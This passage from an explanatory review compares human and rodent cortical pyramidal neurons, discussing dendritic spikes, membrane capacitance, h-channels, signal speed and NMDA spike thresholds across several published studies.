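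Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues had no such measurement for the sodium and calcium channels that produce dendritic spikes, and inferred their lower density from the model and the rat experiments. They also left open whether low channel density is peculiar to humans or typical of large neurons in general. The same laboratory later investigated this question in ten species.

### Rare cells with clear dendritic spikes

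Layer 5 contains two broad classes of pyramidal neuron. Extratelencephalic (ET) cells send axons out of the cerebral hemispheres, for instance to the brainstem or spinal cord. Intratelencephalic (IT) cells connect only to targets within the hemispheres. In rodents, physiologists can tell them apart by injecting a tracer where the axons end and waiting for it to reach the soma, but this method can't be used on tissue removed from a surgical patient.

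Kalmbach, Hodge and colleagues (2021), in *Signature morpho-electric, transcriptomic, and dendritic properties*, identified human ET cells by which genes were active. Using Patch-seq, they recorded from a neuron, measured its gene activity, and compared the result with known mouse cell types. The accompanying dataset, the Allen Institute's *Multimodal Analysis of Human Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, covers 113 neurons from temporal cortex, with gene activity for 25 and traced dendrites for 15. The cells fall into two classes that resemble rodent ET and IT neurons.

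Brian Kalmbach also patched the dendrites of human ET neurons and saw unmistakable dendritic spikes, according to *these rare human neurons generate electrical signals in two different cellular parts*, an Allen Institute news article on the work. The article's claim that other researchers had not found such spikes in living human neurons is too strong, because Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues had recorded dendritic spikes in human layer 5 three years earlier. They described these spikes as weak and found that they failed to reach the soma. Both groups therefore agree that the dendrites can spike, and a clear dendritic spike would contradict the earlier work only if it also drove the soma strongly.

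The gene-based classification exposes a weakness in the 2018 comparison. Moradi Chameh and colleagues put ET cells at 20–30% of the excitatory neurons in layer 5 in mice, but only 2–6% in humans. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues had no gene data and picked the cells with the biggest somas and thickest apical dendrites in both species, expecting to get the same cell type. If this method worked less reliably in humans, where ET cells are so rare, they would have compared rat ET cells partly with human IT cells, and some of the apparent species difference would be a difference between cell types.

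The voltage sag in the recordings is evidence against a large mix-up of cell types. Sag is the partial recovery of the voltage during a negative current step, as HCN channels open. Rodent ET cells show more sag than IT cells, and the distal human dendrites showed as much as the rat ones. But if most of the recorded human cells were ET cells, the findings apply to about one in twenty of the layer's excitatory neurons, and the rest could behave differently.

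Kalmbach and colleagues conclude that ET cells probably have a similar function in both species, with some differences. This fits the picture of the human neuron as a stretched rat neuron quite well, but not the stronger claim that human layer 5 dendrites have lost the ability to generate their own spikes.

### More independent or less influential?

A formula helps to show what is at stake for computation. Add to the point neuron a number of dendritic regions, each of which transforms its own inputs before passing on a result:

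y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ − θ).

As before, the x terms are inputs near the soma. Each g is the output of one dendritic region, a nonlinear function of the synapses on that region, and each a is the strength with which this output reaches the axon. Electrical isolation makes each g depend less on the rest of the cell, so the regions can compute separate things. It also shrinks each a, and a region whose a is close to zero has almost no effect on y, however complex its g is.

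Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues favour the idea that isolation adds computing power, but present it only as a possibility. More compartments, or better separated ones, could process different inputs in parallel before the cell combines the results at the axon. Fişek and Häusser also consider this plausible. Schmidt and Polleux suggest that the distal apical dendrite could act as such a compartment, combining its feedback inputs across several branches before passing on a result.

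This view has some theoretical support. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a 2023 review, describes dendritic compartments as semi-independent units with their own thresholds. It argues that selecting among inputs and changing the weight given to each region both rely heavily on compartmentalization. But a selected input must still reach the soma, and the human recordings cast doubt on whether it does.

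Taken at face value, the same recordings suggest that distant dendrites have little influence on a human layer 5 neuron's output, because their spikes fade before reaching the soma and the cell rarely bursts. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that it would be odd for the brain to use energy processing inputs in the tuft if the results never left the dendrite. They ask whether extreme isolation is a flaw that other mechanisms must correct or a feature that makes the neuron more powerful.

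A weak signal at the soma can still affect whether a cell fires. At the steady attenuation estimated above, a depolarization of 40 mV at the human fork would add about 6 mV at the soma. A brief spike would add less, but perhaps enough to make a cell fire if it is already close to threshold. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues studied dendritic spikes by injecting current at one site at a time, into cells otherwise at rest. In Larkum's experiments, a well-timed action potential at the soma made a calcium spike much easier to trigger. If the same holds in humans, input to the tuft could strongly affect the cell's output when it coincides with firing at the soma, even if it has almost no effect alone.

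The coupling may also vary with the state of the brain. In mice, according to the Allen Institute, general anaesthesia disconnects dendritic signals from the rest of the ET neuron. A brain slice lacks most of the chemical signals that distinguish a waking brain from an anaesthetised one, so the human cell's dendrites may be most isolated in a slice. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues also note that neuromodulators and patterns of synaptic input could compensate for the dendrites' extra length in a living brain.

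Constrictions in the dendritic shaft might also help distant inputs reach the soma. *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons* (2026) reports many of these narrow points in human cortical dendrites. By ordinary cable theory, each one should increase attenuation. The paper proposes that they also create small, high-resistance compartments where a few synapses can trigger a strong local event, and that these events travel towards the soma better than ordinary synaptic signals. The failed spikes in layer 5 are a reason to be cautious about this hypothesis, although Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded them mainly from thick apical dendrites, not the thinnest branches.

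An isolated dendrite could matter without making the cell fire. Fişek and Häusser note that dendritic spikes are thought to trigger changes in synaptic strength as well as contribute to moment-to-moment computation. A spike confined to the tuft could alter the synapses there and so change how the neuron responds later. This would be learning inside the cell, and it would add little to the number of operations the cell performs at any one moment.

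### An experiment that could decide

The dispute is about whether distal dendritic activity changes the cell's output in a way that depends on the details of the input. To answer this, an experimenter would have to vary the distal input while the neuron is firing. More measurements of attenuation would not answer it.

In a slice, one pipette could inject a fluctuating current into the soma of a human ET neuron, to imitate ongoing activity and keep the cell near threshold, while glutamate uncaging activates different combinations of synapses in the tuft. On some trials, a second pipette on the apical trunk could hold the voltage down to suppress dendritic spikes. If the isolated regions contribute real computation, the pattern of action potentials should indicate which combination of synapses was active, and suppressing dendritic spikes should remove much of that information. A point neuron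 fitted to the same inputs should also predict the output poorly. If isolation mostly weakens the tuft, the output should be nearly the same whichever synapses are active. Repeating the protocol in rat ET neurons would show whether the human cell passes on more or less information about its distant inputs.

The slice would still lack natural input, and adding neuromodulators to the bath would only partly make up for that. Fişek and Häusser therefore also call for recordings from dendrites in the working human brain, ideally during complex cognitive tasks. Where that is impractical, they recommend recordings from macaques and marmosets.

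## What helps signals travel through human layer 2/3 dendrites?

Extra dendritic length also delays and weakens synaptic signals in layer 2/3 neurons, unless another property of the cell compensates. Human layer 5 neurons seem to lack such compensation, at least in a slice. For layer 2/3, researchers have proposed several ways the membrane or the shape of the cell could compensate, but the best known of these is now in doubt.

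### A membrane that charges faster

In *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* (2016), Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues estimated that human layer 2/3 neurons have a specific membrane capacitance (Cₘ) of about 0.5 µF/cm², roughly half the value physiologists usually assume for every neuron.

The researchers first estimated membrane capacitance (Cₘ) by fitting models to recordings. They injected 2 ms pulses of current into the somas of six human neurons, averaged the voltage responses, and built a compartmental model of each traced cell. They adjusted Cₘ, the membrane resistance Rₘ and the internal resistivity until the model's voltage decayed as it had in the recording. The tracings left out spines, so the researchers enlarged the dendritic membrane by a factor of 1.9, based on about 16,000 spines in post-mortem tissue. The best fits gave a Cₘ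 of 0.47 µF/cm² for the human cells and 1.09 µF/cm² for four mouse cells.

Nucleated patches gave a direct measurement of membrane capacitance. The experimenter slowly withdraws the pipette, pulling the nucleus out of the cell wrapped in a piece of membrane. The patch is nearly spherical, so its diameter gives its surface area. A 5 mV step produces a brief charging current, which gives the total capacitance, and dividing that by the area gives the capacitance per unit area, Cₘ. Cₘ averaged 0.51 µF/cm² in five human cells and 0.83 µF/cm² in seven mouse cells.

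With Rₘ = 20,000 Ω·cm², lowering Cₘ from 1 to 0.5 µF/cm² shortens the membrane time constant τₘ (RₘCₘ) from 20 ms to 10 ms. The length constant λ does not depend on Cₘ, so a steady voltage travels no better than before. A changing voltage does, because less charge goes into the membrane along the way. For a signal that oscillates at frequency f, the length constant shrinks to

λ_f = λ·√(2/(1 + √(1 + (2πfτₘ)²))).

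In the 2 µm dendrite from the layer 5 example (λ = 816 µm), a 50 Hz signal keeps 31% of its amplitude after 500 µm if τₘ is 20 ms and 41% if τₘ is 10 ms, compared with 54% for a steady voltage. The signal also arrives sooner with the shorter τₘ. Far from its origin, the peak of a passive signal in a long dendrite moves at about 2λ/τₘ, which is 0.08 m/s for 20 ms and 0.16 m/s for 10 ms.

Eyal and colleagues simulated one human neuron with a membrane capacitance of 0.45 µF/cm² and again with 0.9 µF/cm². With the lower value, the soma's response to a distant synapse was 84% larger for a basal input and 93% larger for an apical one. For an input to the tuft, the delay between the peak in the dendrite and the peak at the soma fell from 39 to 20 ms. About 100 synapses, instead of 170, had to be active together for the cell to have a 50% chance of firing. Action potentials also travelled about 65%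 faster in an unmyelinated axon with the lower capacitance.

These figures compare a human neuron with a hypothetical version that has ordinary capacitance and the same Rₘ, about 39,000 Ω·cm². That gives the hypothetical version a time constant (τₘ) of 35 ms. In the mouse cells, τₘ was 16.1 ms, almost the same as the 16.5 ms in the human cells, because the fits that gave human neurons a low Cₘ also gave them a high Rₘ. Human and mouse neurons therefore have about the same time to add up successive inputs. Halving Cₘ and doubling Rₘ leaves τₘ unchanged, increases λ by 41%, and halves the charge each patch of membrane needs for a given change in voltage. Distant synapses would still benefit from these changes, but less than the simulations suggest.

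### Does the low value hold up?

In human layer 5, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues found the same capacitance as in rats. Both results could be right if the layers differ, but later measurements in layer 2/3 make this explanation less likely. Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025, *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*) measured capacitance in nucleated patches from 19 human and 20 rat neurons and found a difference of only 10%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). They also cite a 2022 study by Gooch and colleagues that found no difference in layer 2/3.

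| Layer 2/3 measurement | Human Cₘ, µF/cm² (cells) | Rodent Cₘ, µF/cm² (cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Model fits, Eyal and colleagues | 0.47 (6) | 1.09 (4 mouse) |
| Nucleated patches, Eyal and colleagues | 0.51 (5) | 0.83 (7 mouse) |
| Nucleated patches, Oláh and colleagues | 0.99 (19) | 1.09 (20 rat) |
| Model fits, Oláh and colleagues | 0.70 (5) | 1.11 (4 rat) |

The patch technique does not obviously explain the conflict, since both groups followed the same published procedure and got fairly similar values in rodents. An error in estimating patch size could matter, because area depends on the square of the diameter. But Eyal and colleagues would have had to overestimate the diameters of their human patches by about 40%, without doing the same in mice. The two groups also used different tissue. Eyal and colleagues took five patches from the temporal cortex of three patients, while Oláh and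 colleagues used frontal, temporal and parietal tissue from a larger and, on average, older group. Capacitance might vary between people or regions, but neither dataset is large enough to show this.

The model fits depend on more assumptions. In *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, the fitted human capacitance is 37% below the rat value, although patches from the same laboratory hardly differ between the species. Part of this gap comes from the correction for spines. Oláh and colleagues enlarged the dendritic membrane by a factor of 1.9 in human cells and 1.5 in rat cells, and a larger area lowers the capacitance per unit area needed to fit the same recording. With the same factor in both species, the gap would shrink to about 20%. Spines cannot fully explain the low capacitance in the earlier fits by Eyal and colleagues, however. Even if human dendrites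 had no spines, their estimate of 0.47 µF/cm² would rise only to about 0.9.

Both sets of fits also left out the current through HCN channels. When Eyal and colleagues added this current to their models, the best-fitting capacitance rose from about 0.45 to as much as 0.76 µF/cm², but the match to the first few milliseconds worsened, which they took as evidence for the lower value. If human neurons have more of these channels than rodent neurons, leaving out the current could still lower the human estimate more than the rodent one.

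Both groups found no difference in membrane thickness between species under an electron microscope, although a thicker membrane would be the simplest physical explanation for a low capacitance. Eyal and colleagues suggest that human membranes contain a different mix of lipids, but they did not test this.

A normal or slightly reduced capacitance now looks more likely than a halved one. This also casts doubt on the high Rₘ estimate, because a model has to reproduce the measured time constant, so a fit that underestimates Cₘ will tend to overestimate Rₘ.

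### Better timing from h-channels

HCN channels, or h-channels, carried a weaker current in human layer 5 dendrites than in rat ones. In layer 2/3, however, Kalmbach and colleagues reported in 2018 that h-channels play a larger part in human pyramidal neurons than in mouse ones. The human cells have a less negative resting voltage and a larger sag. According to *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, they also express more HCN1, one of the proteins that form these channels.

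The current through h-channels opposes changes in voltage, but with a delay. After a synapse raises the voltage, some h-channels close, and the loss of their inward current helps pull the voltage back down, so the synaptic response ends sooner. Kalmbach and colleagues simulated a human neuron with 1,000 synapses along its apical dendrite, with and without h-channels. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) reports that, in these simulations, the channels made synaptic responses at the soma faster and reduced how much successive responses added up.

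In the same simulations, h-channels helped signals in the theta range, roughly 4 to 8 Hz, reach the soma. The channels have time to counteract slower voltage changes, and the membrane's capacitance weakens faster ones, so signals in between get through best. Theta rhythms accompany attention and memory, but the simulations do not show that this effect has a role in either.

These channels leak at rest, which shortens the dendrite's length constant (λ). A neuron with more of them therefore has faster but smaller responses at the soma, so the channels only partly offset the dendrite's length.

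A larger sag may not mean more h-channels. *Modeling Reveals Human–Rodent Differences in H-Current Kinetics Influencing Resonance*, a study of layer 5, points to differences between humans and rodents in how quickly the channels open and close. A model that matches the human sag only by adding rodent channels could still get the timing wrong.

### Longer paths with the same delay

Oláh and colleagues triggered an action potential in one of two connected layer 2/3 neurons and timed the start of the response at the soma of the other. The average delay was 1.13 ms in 19 rat pairs and 1.11 ms in 17 human pairs. In 11 of the pairs, they also traced the shortest path from soma to soma through a likely synapse. This path averaged 260 µm in rats and 402 µm in humans, so the human signals travelled about 55% farther in about the same time.

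To find out where the signals saved time, the researchers recorded from the soma and a second point on the same cell. For axons, the second point was the swollen end that forms where slicing cuts the axon. For dendrites, they placed the second pipette on the shaft, on average about 150 µm from the soma. They triggered an action potential at the soma and timed its arrival in the dendrite. They then injected a brief current into the dendrite to imitate synaptic input and timed the response at the soma.

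| Signal | Rat speed, m/s (cells) | Human speed, m/s (cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Action potential along the axon | 0.85 (8) | 0.85 (9) |
| Action potential travelling back into the dendrite | 0.233 (46) | 0.344 (62) |
| Synapse-like signal travelling to the soma | 0.074 (24) | 0.093 (24) |

Axons conducted equally fast in humans and rats. In human dendrites, action potentials travelled 47% faster than in rat dendrites, and synapse-like signals 26% faster. This difference is in the direction the paired recordings suggest, but may be too small to explain them fully. Dividing the traced path lengths by these speeds gives a travel time about 0.4 ms longer in humans than in rats. Without the faster dendrites it would be about 0.7 ms longer, so the speed-up would cancel only about half of the extra delay. The calculation is rough, because it gives travel times longer than the measured delays in both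 species. The 11 traced pairs are also too few to rule out a difference of a few tenths of a millisecond.

Age or brain region could also account for some of the difference in speed. The rats were 19 to 46 days old, while the patients averaged 49 years, and all the rat tissue came from the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch.

### Why are human dendrites faster?

Human dendrites were slightly thicker than rat dendrites between the two pipettes (2.27 µm compared with 2.03 µm). In a long passive dendrite, signal speed is proportional to the length constant λ, which is proportional to the square root of the diameter. A 12% thicker dendrite would therefore carry signals only about 6% faster, much less than the 26% that Oláh and colleagues measured.

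The researchers used models of five human and four rat neurons to look for the rest of the explanation. They first gave every cell the same membrane properties, so that only shape differed. Over the range of distances in the experiments, the delay from dendrite to soma averaged 2.45 ms in the human models and 3.3 ms in the rat models. The human signals were still faster when distance was expressed in units of λ and time in units of τₘ, which removes the effect of thickness in a uniform dendrite.

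The researchers then exchanged basal dendrites between the human and rat models. The basal tree has a membrane area of about 23,600 µm² in the human models and 9,100 µm² in the rat models. When every cell had the basal tree of the same rat neuron, the average delay in the human cells rose to 3.42 ms and the difference between species disappeared. Signals in rat cells became faster when the cells had human basal trees.

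It seems odd that basal dendrites should affect a signal in the apical dendrite. The explanation is that current arriving at the soma flows on into the basal tree. A large basal tree draws in current quickly, so the voltage at the soma peaks and starts to fall sooner. In mathematical terms, the voltage after a brief input is a sum of decaying exponentials,

V(t) = c₀e^(−t/τ₀) + c₁e^(−t/τ₁) + c₂e^(−t/τ₂) + …

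Here τ₀ is the membrane time constant, and the shorter constants describe how fast charge spreads between parts of the cell. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* measures the load on the soma as the conductance of the dendrites divided by that of the soma alone. This ratio is about 40 in a human cell and 20 in a mouse cell. A larger load shortens the short time constants further, so the voltage at the soma changes faster.

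A large basal tree helps apical signals arrive on time, but the load it adds also makes them smaller. In the formula for a dendrite that opens into a larger structure, raising the load B from 4 to 8 lowers the steady voltage that arrives after 500 µm from 26% to 16%.

Oláh and colleagues ranked the causes but did not give percentage shares. Among the properties of the cells, the load from the basal tree had the greatest effect on delay, followed by the thickness of the apical dendrite. Membrane properties such as capacitance had very little effect. In one sentence of their discussion, they call thickness the primary cause, but their simulations support the basal tree.

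The evidence against a role for ion channels is weaker. Blocking h-channels slowed back-propagating action potentials from 0.32 to 0.27 m/s in eight human cells, but the change was not statistically significant in this small sample. The result is also weak evidence about synaptic signals, which Kalmbach and colleagues had predicted h-channels would affect. With sodium channels, calcium channels and NMDA receptors blocked, an imitation action potential still travelled more than twice as fast in human dendrites as in rat ones, but with eight cells per species the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). One reviewer of the paper by Oláh and colleagues concluded that active membrane properties might still contribute.

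The load may also help the neuron time its firing more precisely. The dendrites draw current from the start of the axon as well as from the soma. Tore and colleagues describe models by Eyal and others in which a larger dendritic tree makes the action potential begin more abruptly, which lets a neuron time its firing more precisely to a rapidly changing input. The 2025 modelling review cites experiments in which human layer 2/3 neurons followed fluctuations of up to about 400 to 600 Hz, compared with 100 to 200 Hz in rats. The cells fire more slowly than this, but the timing of their action potentials, pooled over many cycles, reflects the fluctuation.

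### The limits of an enlarged rodent model

Doubling every length and diameter in a model rat neuron, while leaving the membrane unchanged, increases the length constant (λ) by only 41%. Each dendrite therefore becomes 41% longer relative to λ, and passive signals take about 41% longer to reach the soma. The basal and apical dendrites grow by the same factor, so the balance between them stays roughly the same. In the human cells of Oláh and colleagues, the basal tree had 2.6 times the area of the rat's, while the apical trunk near the soma was only 12% thicker. The enlarged rat model would lack this imbalance, and its nearby inputs would arrive too late.

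A fixed change to the membrane would not correct the model. Halving the capacitance would speed up the signals, but probably for the wrong reason, and the right number of h-channels depends on the layer. Schmidt and Polleux see a broader contrast between the layers, with upper-layer neurons specialised for communication between distant dendrites and the soma, and layer 5 neurons for isolating the two.

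A model with these errors would not necessarily understate how much a human neuron computes. Similar delays and time constants let a larger cell respond about as quickly as a smaller one, but they do not by themselves add operations. The ability to follow faster inputs is more likely to be a real gain, though it concerns the precision of the output more than the processing inside the dendrites.

The compensation may also be limited to inputs near the soma. Oláh and colleagues recorded only up to 289 µm from the soma. In their simulations of the whole apical tree, the longest delays were about 25 ms in human cells and 13 ms in rat cells, so signals from the most distant synapses still took much longer to arrive in human cells. Those simulations were passive, and dendritic spikes could change the result if enough neighbouring synapses were active together to trigger them.

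## Do human dendrites amplify clustered synaptic input more than rodent dendrites?

Human layer 2/3 dendrites can produce NMDA spikes, but there is no good evidence that a human branch produces them more readily than a rodent one, and one set of experiments suggests that it produces them less readily. A whole human neuron may still be able to produce more of them at once, because it has more branches and they are better isolated from each other, but so far only models support this.

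### From one synapse to an NMDA spike

Excitatory synapses use two main types of glutamate receptor. AMPA receptors open when glutamate binds, whatever the voltage, and their current fades within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors stay active for tens of milliseconds, but magnesium blocks most of their channels until the voltage rises. Modellers usually describe this block with an equation that Jahr and Stevens published in 1990. The unblocked fraction of the NMDA conductance at voltage V is

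B(V) = 1/(1 + n[Mg²⁺]e^(−γV)).

Here [Mg²⁺] is the magnesium concentration outside the cell, n is a constant, and γ sets how steeply the block depends on voltage. The current is g·B(V)·(V − E), where g is the conductance without any block and E is the voltage at which the current stops, about 0 mV.

In *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues (2018) fitted this equation to recordings from human layer 2/3. Their values (g = 1.31 nS, γ = 0.077 per mV, n = 0.28 per mM and 1 mM of magnesium) give the following currents for one synapse.

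| Voltage | NMDA conductance unblocked | Inward current |
|---|---|---|
| −86 mV (rest) | 0.5% | 0.5 pA |
| −60 mV | 3% | 3 pA |
| −40 mV | 14% | 7 pA |
| −20 mV | 43% | 11 pA |
| 0 mV | 78% | 0 pA |

The inward current through AMPA receptors shrinks as the voltage approaches 0 mV, so depolarization limits itself. NMDA receptor current instead grows about twentyfold between rest and −20 mV, because the magnesium block lifts faster than the driving voltage falls.

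Eyal and colleagues simulated neighbouring synapses active together on a 20 µm stretch of basal dendrite. A single synapse raises the voltage in the head of its spine by about 13 mV and in the dendrite below by about 10 mV. Almost all of this comes from AMPA receptors, since about 99% of the NMDA conductance is still blocked. With fewer than ten synapses, AMPA receptors still supply most of the current. As more synapses are activated, the voltage they share lifts the NMDA block at all of them, and the combined response exceeds the sum of the individual ones. In one example branch, activating 19 synapses produced an NMDA spike. The inward current exceeded the current leaving the branch, so the voltage kept rising towards 0 mV and stayed high until the NMDA receptors closed.

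The number of synapses needed therefore depends on how much current each one supplies and how quickly the branch loses it to the rest of the cell. Human synapses probably supply more current than rodent ones, but human branches may also lose it faster.

### Stronger synapses

Eyal and colleagues simulated synaptic input at 5,152 sites in six human neurons and found that triggering an NMDA spike took 20 ± 10 synapses (mean ± standard deviation) within 20 µm. They counted a spike when the local voltage stayed at −40 mV or above for at least 20 ms. On the terminal branches, where a small current produces a large voltage change, 14 ± 8 synapses were enough. The numbers are similar in models of rodent dendrites, although human dendrites are longer. They attribute the similarity partly to stronger human synapses, with estimated conductances per contact of 0.88 nS for AMPA and 1.31 nS for NMDA,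 compared with 0.3–0.5 nS and about 0.4 nS in rodents.

These conductances come from fitting models to recordings from the soma. The researchers estimated the AMPA conductance from recordings of ten pairs of connected neurons. No one had traced these cells, so the researchers fitted the responses in a model of another human neuron. They also assumed five synaptic contacts per connection, as in rodents. With ten contacts, the conductance per contact would be about half as large. The total for the connection, about 4.4 nS in humans and 2 nS in rats, hardly depends on this assumption.

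To estimate the NMDA parameters, they stimulated axons at six sites near the apical dendrites of three neurons, with and without a drug that blocks AMPA receptors. They fitted the parameters to one response from a cell they had traced. The same parameters reproduced the other five responses, but the sample is small.

The NMDA spikes in this work occurred only in simulations. The simulated dendrites had no other voltage-gated channels, and the models used half the usual membrane capacitance, a value that later measurements put in doubt.

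Eyal and colleagues also credit the human receptors' steeper voltage dependence (their γ is 0.077, compared with Jahr and Stevens's 0.062). The equation suggests that this matters less than the larger conductance. If n is unchanged, a higher γ leaves fewer channels unblocked at every negative voltage (14% instead of 23% at −40 mV). This makes the response start more abruptly, but it doesn't reduce the number of synapses needed to trigger it.

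Later recordings support the claim that human synapses are strong. Hunt, Leibner and colleagues (2023), in *Strong and reliable synaptic communication between pyramidal neurons*, compared connections between layer 2/3 neurons in the human middle temporal gyrus and the corresponding area in mice. The human connections were three times as strong and never failed, whereas the mouse connections failed 25% of the time. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* also describes human connections as reliable, with responses that weaken during repeated firing but recover very quickly.

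Connected pairs of neurons share a similar number of synapses in humans and rodents, according to *New strong and reliable human neuron connections discovered* (2023), a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university that took part in the work. The extra strength therefore does not seem to come from extra contacts, and the assumption of five contacts is more plausible.

Hunt and colleagues used a model to estimate that the conductance and voltage change in spines are three to four times as large in humans as in mice. Their model predicted that a single human connection should activate NMDA receptors noticeably. They tested this by blocking the receptors, and found that NMDA current made the response larger and longer in human cells but not in mouse cells. In 2018, Eyal and colleagues had expected almost no NMDA current from a single connection, so their model may overstate how much input is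 needed before NMDA receptors begin to contribute.

A larger response to one connection should bring a branch closer to an NMDA spike, though it is not itself one. Hunt and colleagues also suggest that the longer responses could help networks stay active, as working memory requires, and so contribute to language, but their recordings from pairs of cells in a slice do not test this.

### Fewer NMDA spikes in human dendrites

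Testa-Silva, Rosier and colleagues (2022) stimulated dendrites in slices and recorded from the soma. In *High synaptic threshold for dendritic NMDA spike generation*, they report that human branches do not spike easily, despite their strong synapses.

They first used iontophoresis, in which a current pushes charged glutamate out of a fine pipette. They placed the pipette within 5 µm of a basal or oblique dendrite, about 150 µm from the soma, and released more glutamate with each pulse. An NMDA spike should appear as a sudden jump in the response, and a drug that blocks NMDA receptors should make the response grow linearly instead. Three of nine human neurons behaved this way. They did not test mouse neurons in this experiment, though members of the group had reliably evoked NMDA spikes in rodents with the same method.

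They then stimulated axons next to basal dendrites with brief electrical pulses, so that natural synapses released the glutamate. This produced NMDA spikes in 2 of 8 human neurons (25%) and 11 of 15 mouse neurons (73%). The difference was statistically significant, but would not have been if one more human neuron had produced an NMDA spike. The researchers had recorded from 18 human neurons, but could include only those with data from both before and after the drug.

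Testa-Silva and colleagues explain the result by the thickness of human dendrites. In a long dendrite, the voltage change produced by a steady current is proportional to

√(RₘRᵢ)/d^(3/2),

where d is the diameter and Rₘ and Rᵢ are the membrane resistance and internal resistivity. In their models of one human and one mouse neuron, the basal dendrites averaged 1.34 µm across in the human cell and 0.72 µm in the mouse cell, measured 150 µm from the soma. With the same membrane, the human dendrite would need about 2.5 times as much current for the same change in voltage.

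Their simulations gave a similar result. With synapses of equal strength in both species, human branches needed about twice as many synapses to spike as rodent branches did. They then varied one property at a time in a simplified cell with a soma and a single dendrite. Widening the dendrite from 0.75 to 1.25 µm roughly doubled the threshold, while changes in length, membrane resistance, capacitance and resting voltage had much less effect.

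This explanation works best close to the soma, since human and mouse dendrites were about equally thick beyond 150 µm in Kanari and colleagues' tracings. The difference between the species also shrank towards the tips of the branches in Testa-Silva and colleagues' simulations. Their experiments may therefore provide little evidence about the distant branches, where NMDA spikes should be easiest to trigger.

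### Choosing the spines one by one

In *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Yoon (2024) used glutamate uncaging to control how many spines were active and where, activating up to 35 spines over 30 to 50 µm of dendrite. The dataset covers 172 cells from 22 patients, but the averages for how inputs combine come from only 60 dendrites.

Tuft, oblique and basal dendrites all responded to clustered input more strongly than the sum of their responses to the individual inputs. The threshold for this amplification fell with distance from the apical trunk. Yoon found a similar rule in rat layer 2/3 and layer 5 neurons. If this rule holds, an oblique dendrite close to the trunk should have a higher threshold than a distant tuft branch in either species, and averaging over the whole cell would hide this difference.

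A thick trunk draws current away from nearby branches, which would explain the rule. The two modelling studies show the same pattern. In the simulations of Eyal and colleagues, terminal branches needed fewer synapses than the average site, and in those of Testa-Silva and colleagues, the threshold fell towards the branch tips. The effect of location is therefore better supported than any difference between species.

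Yoon did not see anti-coincidence, a weaker response to two inputs together than to either alone, which other researchers have reported in human layer 2/3.

The work is a single-author preprint, and no journal version seems to have followed. Another copy, on bioRxiv, is now marked as withdrawn because of data ownership concerns, with a request not to cite the work. These concerns do not imply that the measurements are wrong, but they make review and independent checking less likely. Yoon's results are better treated as provisional support than as a refutation of Testa-Silva and colleagues.

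### Can the results be reconciled?

The three studies used different inputs and counted different events.

| | Eyal and colleagues | Testa-Silva and colleagues (experiments) | Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Simulated synapses within 20 µm | Glutamate from a pipette, or stimulated axons | Uncaging at up to 35 chosen spines |
| Location | Throughout the dendrites | Basal and oblique dendrites, about 150 µm from the soma | Tuft, oblique and basal dendrites |
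| Event counted | At least −40 mV in the branch for 20 ms | A jump in the somatic response that depends on NMDA receptors | A response larger than the sum of its parts |
| Human result | About 20 synapses needed | Spikes in 3 of 9 and 2 of 8 cells | Amplification on all three dendrite types |
| Rodent comparison | Similar number of synapses | Spikes in 11 of 15 mouse cells with stimulated axons | Similar rule in rats |

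The models are easier to reconcile than the experiments. Testa-Silva and colleagues gave every synapse an NMDA conductance of 0.5 nS in both species, while Eyal and colleagues used 1.31 nS for human synapses. If a human branch needs twice as much total conductance as a mouse branch, but each human synapse has two to three times the conductance, the human branch needs about the same number of synapses or fewer. If each human synapse has three to four times the conductance, as Hunt and colleagues estimate, the human branch would need half to two thirds as many. This calculation is rough because an active synapse supplies less current as the local voltage approaches 0 mV.

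Stronger synapses cannot explain why so few human cells spiked when Testa-Silva and colleagues stimulated axons. The axons acted through real human synapses, so the result already included any extra strength. The researchers were surprised that stronger synapses and larger spines did not compensate for the thicker dendrites.

The electrode may have activated fewer synapses in human tissue. The older anatomical counts give human cortex less than half as many synapses per cubic millimetre as mouse cortex, so the same pulse might reach fewer of them. Testa-Silva and colleagues could set the pulse's strength but could not count the active synapses. A human branch could therefore have failed to spike because it received less input, even if its threshold was no higher. This would not explain the low success rate with iontophoresis, which does not depend on axons.

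Some human spikes might also have been too small to recognise at the soma. The average somatic input resistance was 36 MΩ in the human cells and 88 MΩ in the mouse cells, so the same steady current arriving from a dendrite would change the somatic voltage only about 40% as much in the human cells. The researchers sorted cells by the size and steepness of the somatic response, so they could have missed spikes in some human cells. But blocking NMDA receptors had no significant effect in the human cells that they classed as not spiking during iontophoresis, so they probably did not miss many large spikes.

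Yoon's method avoids uncertainty about how many spines are active, and it can detect weak amplification as well as full spikes. Human dendrites could therefore amplify input in Yoon's experiments and still rarely produce the abrupt jumps that Testa-Silva and colleagues looked for. But in uncaging, the laser largely determines how much glutamate each spine receives. The number of spines needed therefore applies to natural input only if the experimenter matches the laser pulse to a natural synaptic response, which may be larger in human cells than in rat cells.

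If the rule is the same in humans and rodents, as Yoon reports, it is unclear why similar stimulation produces spikes in most mouse cells but few human ones. The mice were 6 to 8 weeks old and the patients were adults of up to about 70, so age, illness or medication could have contributed, as Testa-Silva and colleagues acknowledge. The studies also disagree about weak input. Hunt and colleagues found an NMDA contribution to single connections only in human cells, but Testa-Silva and colleagues found no species difference in the balance of NMDA and AMPA current at their weakest stimulus.

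Glutamate uncaging on human and mouse dendrites in the same laboratory could answer much of this question if the researchers used the same cortical region, matched the position on the dendritic tree, and calibrated the laser separately for each species.

### How many branches can spike at once?

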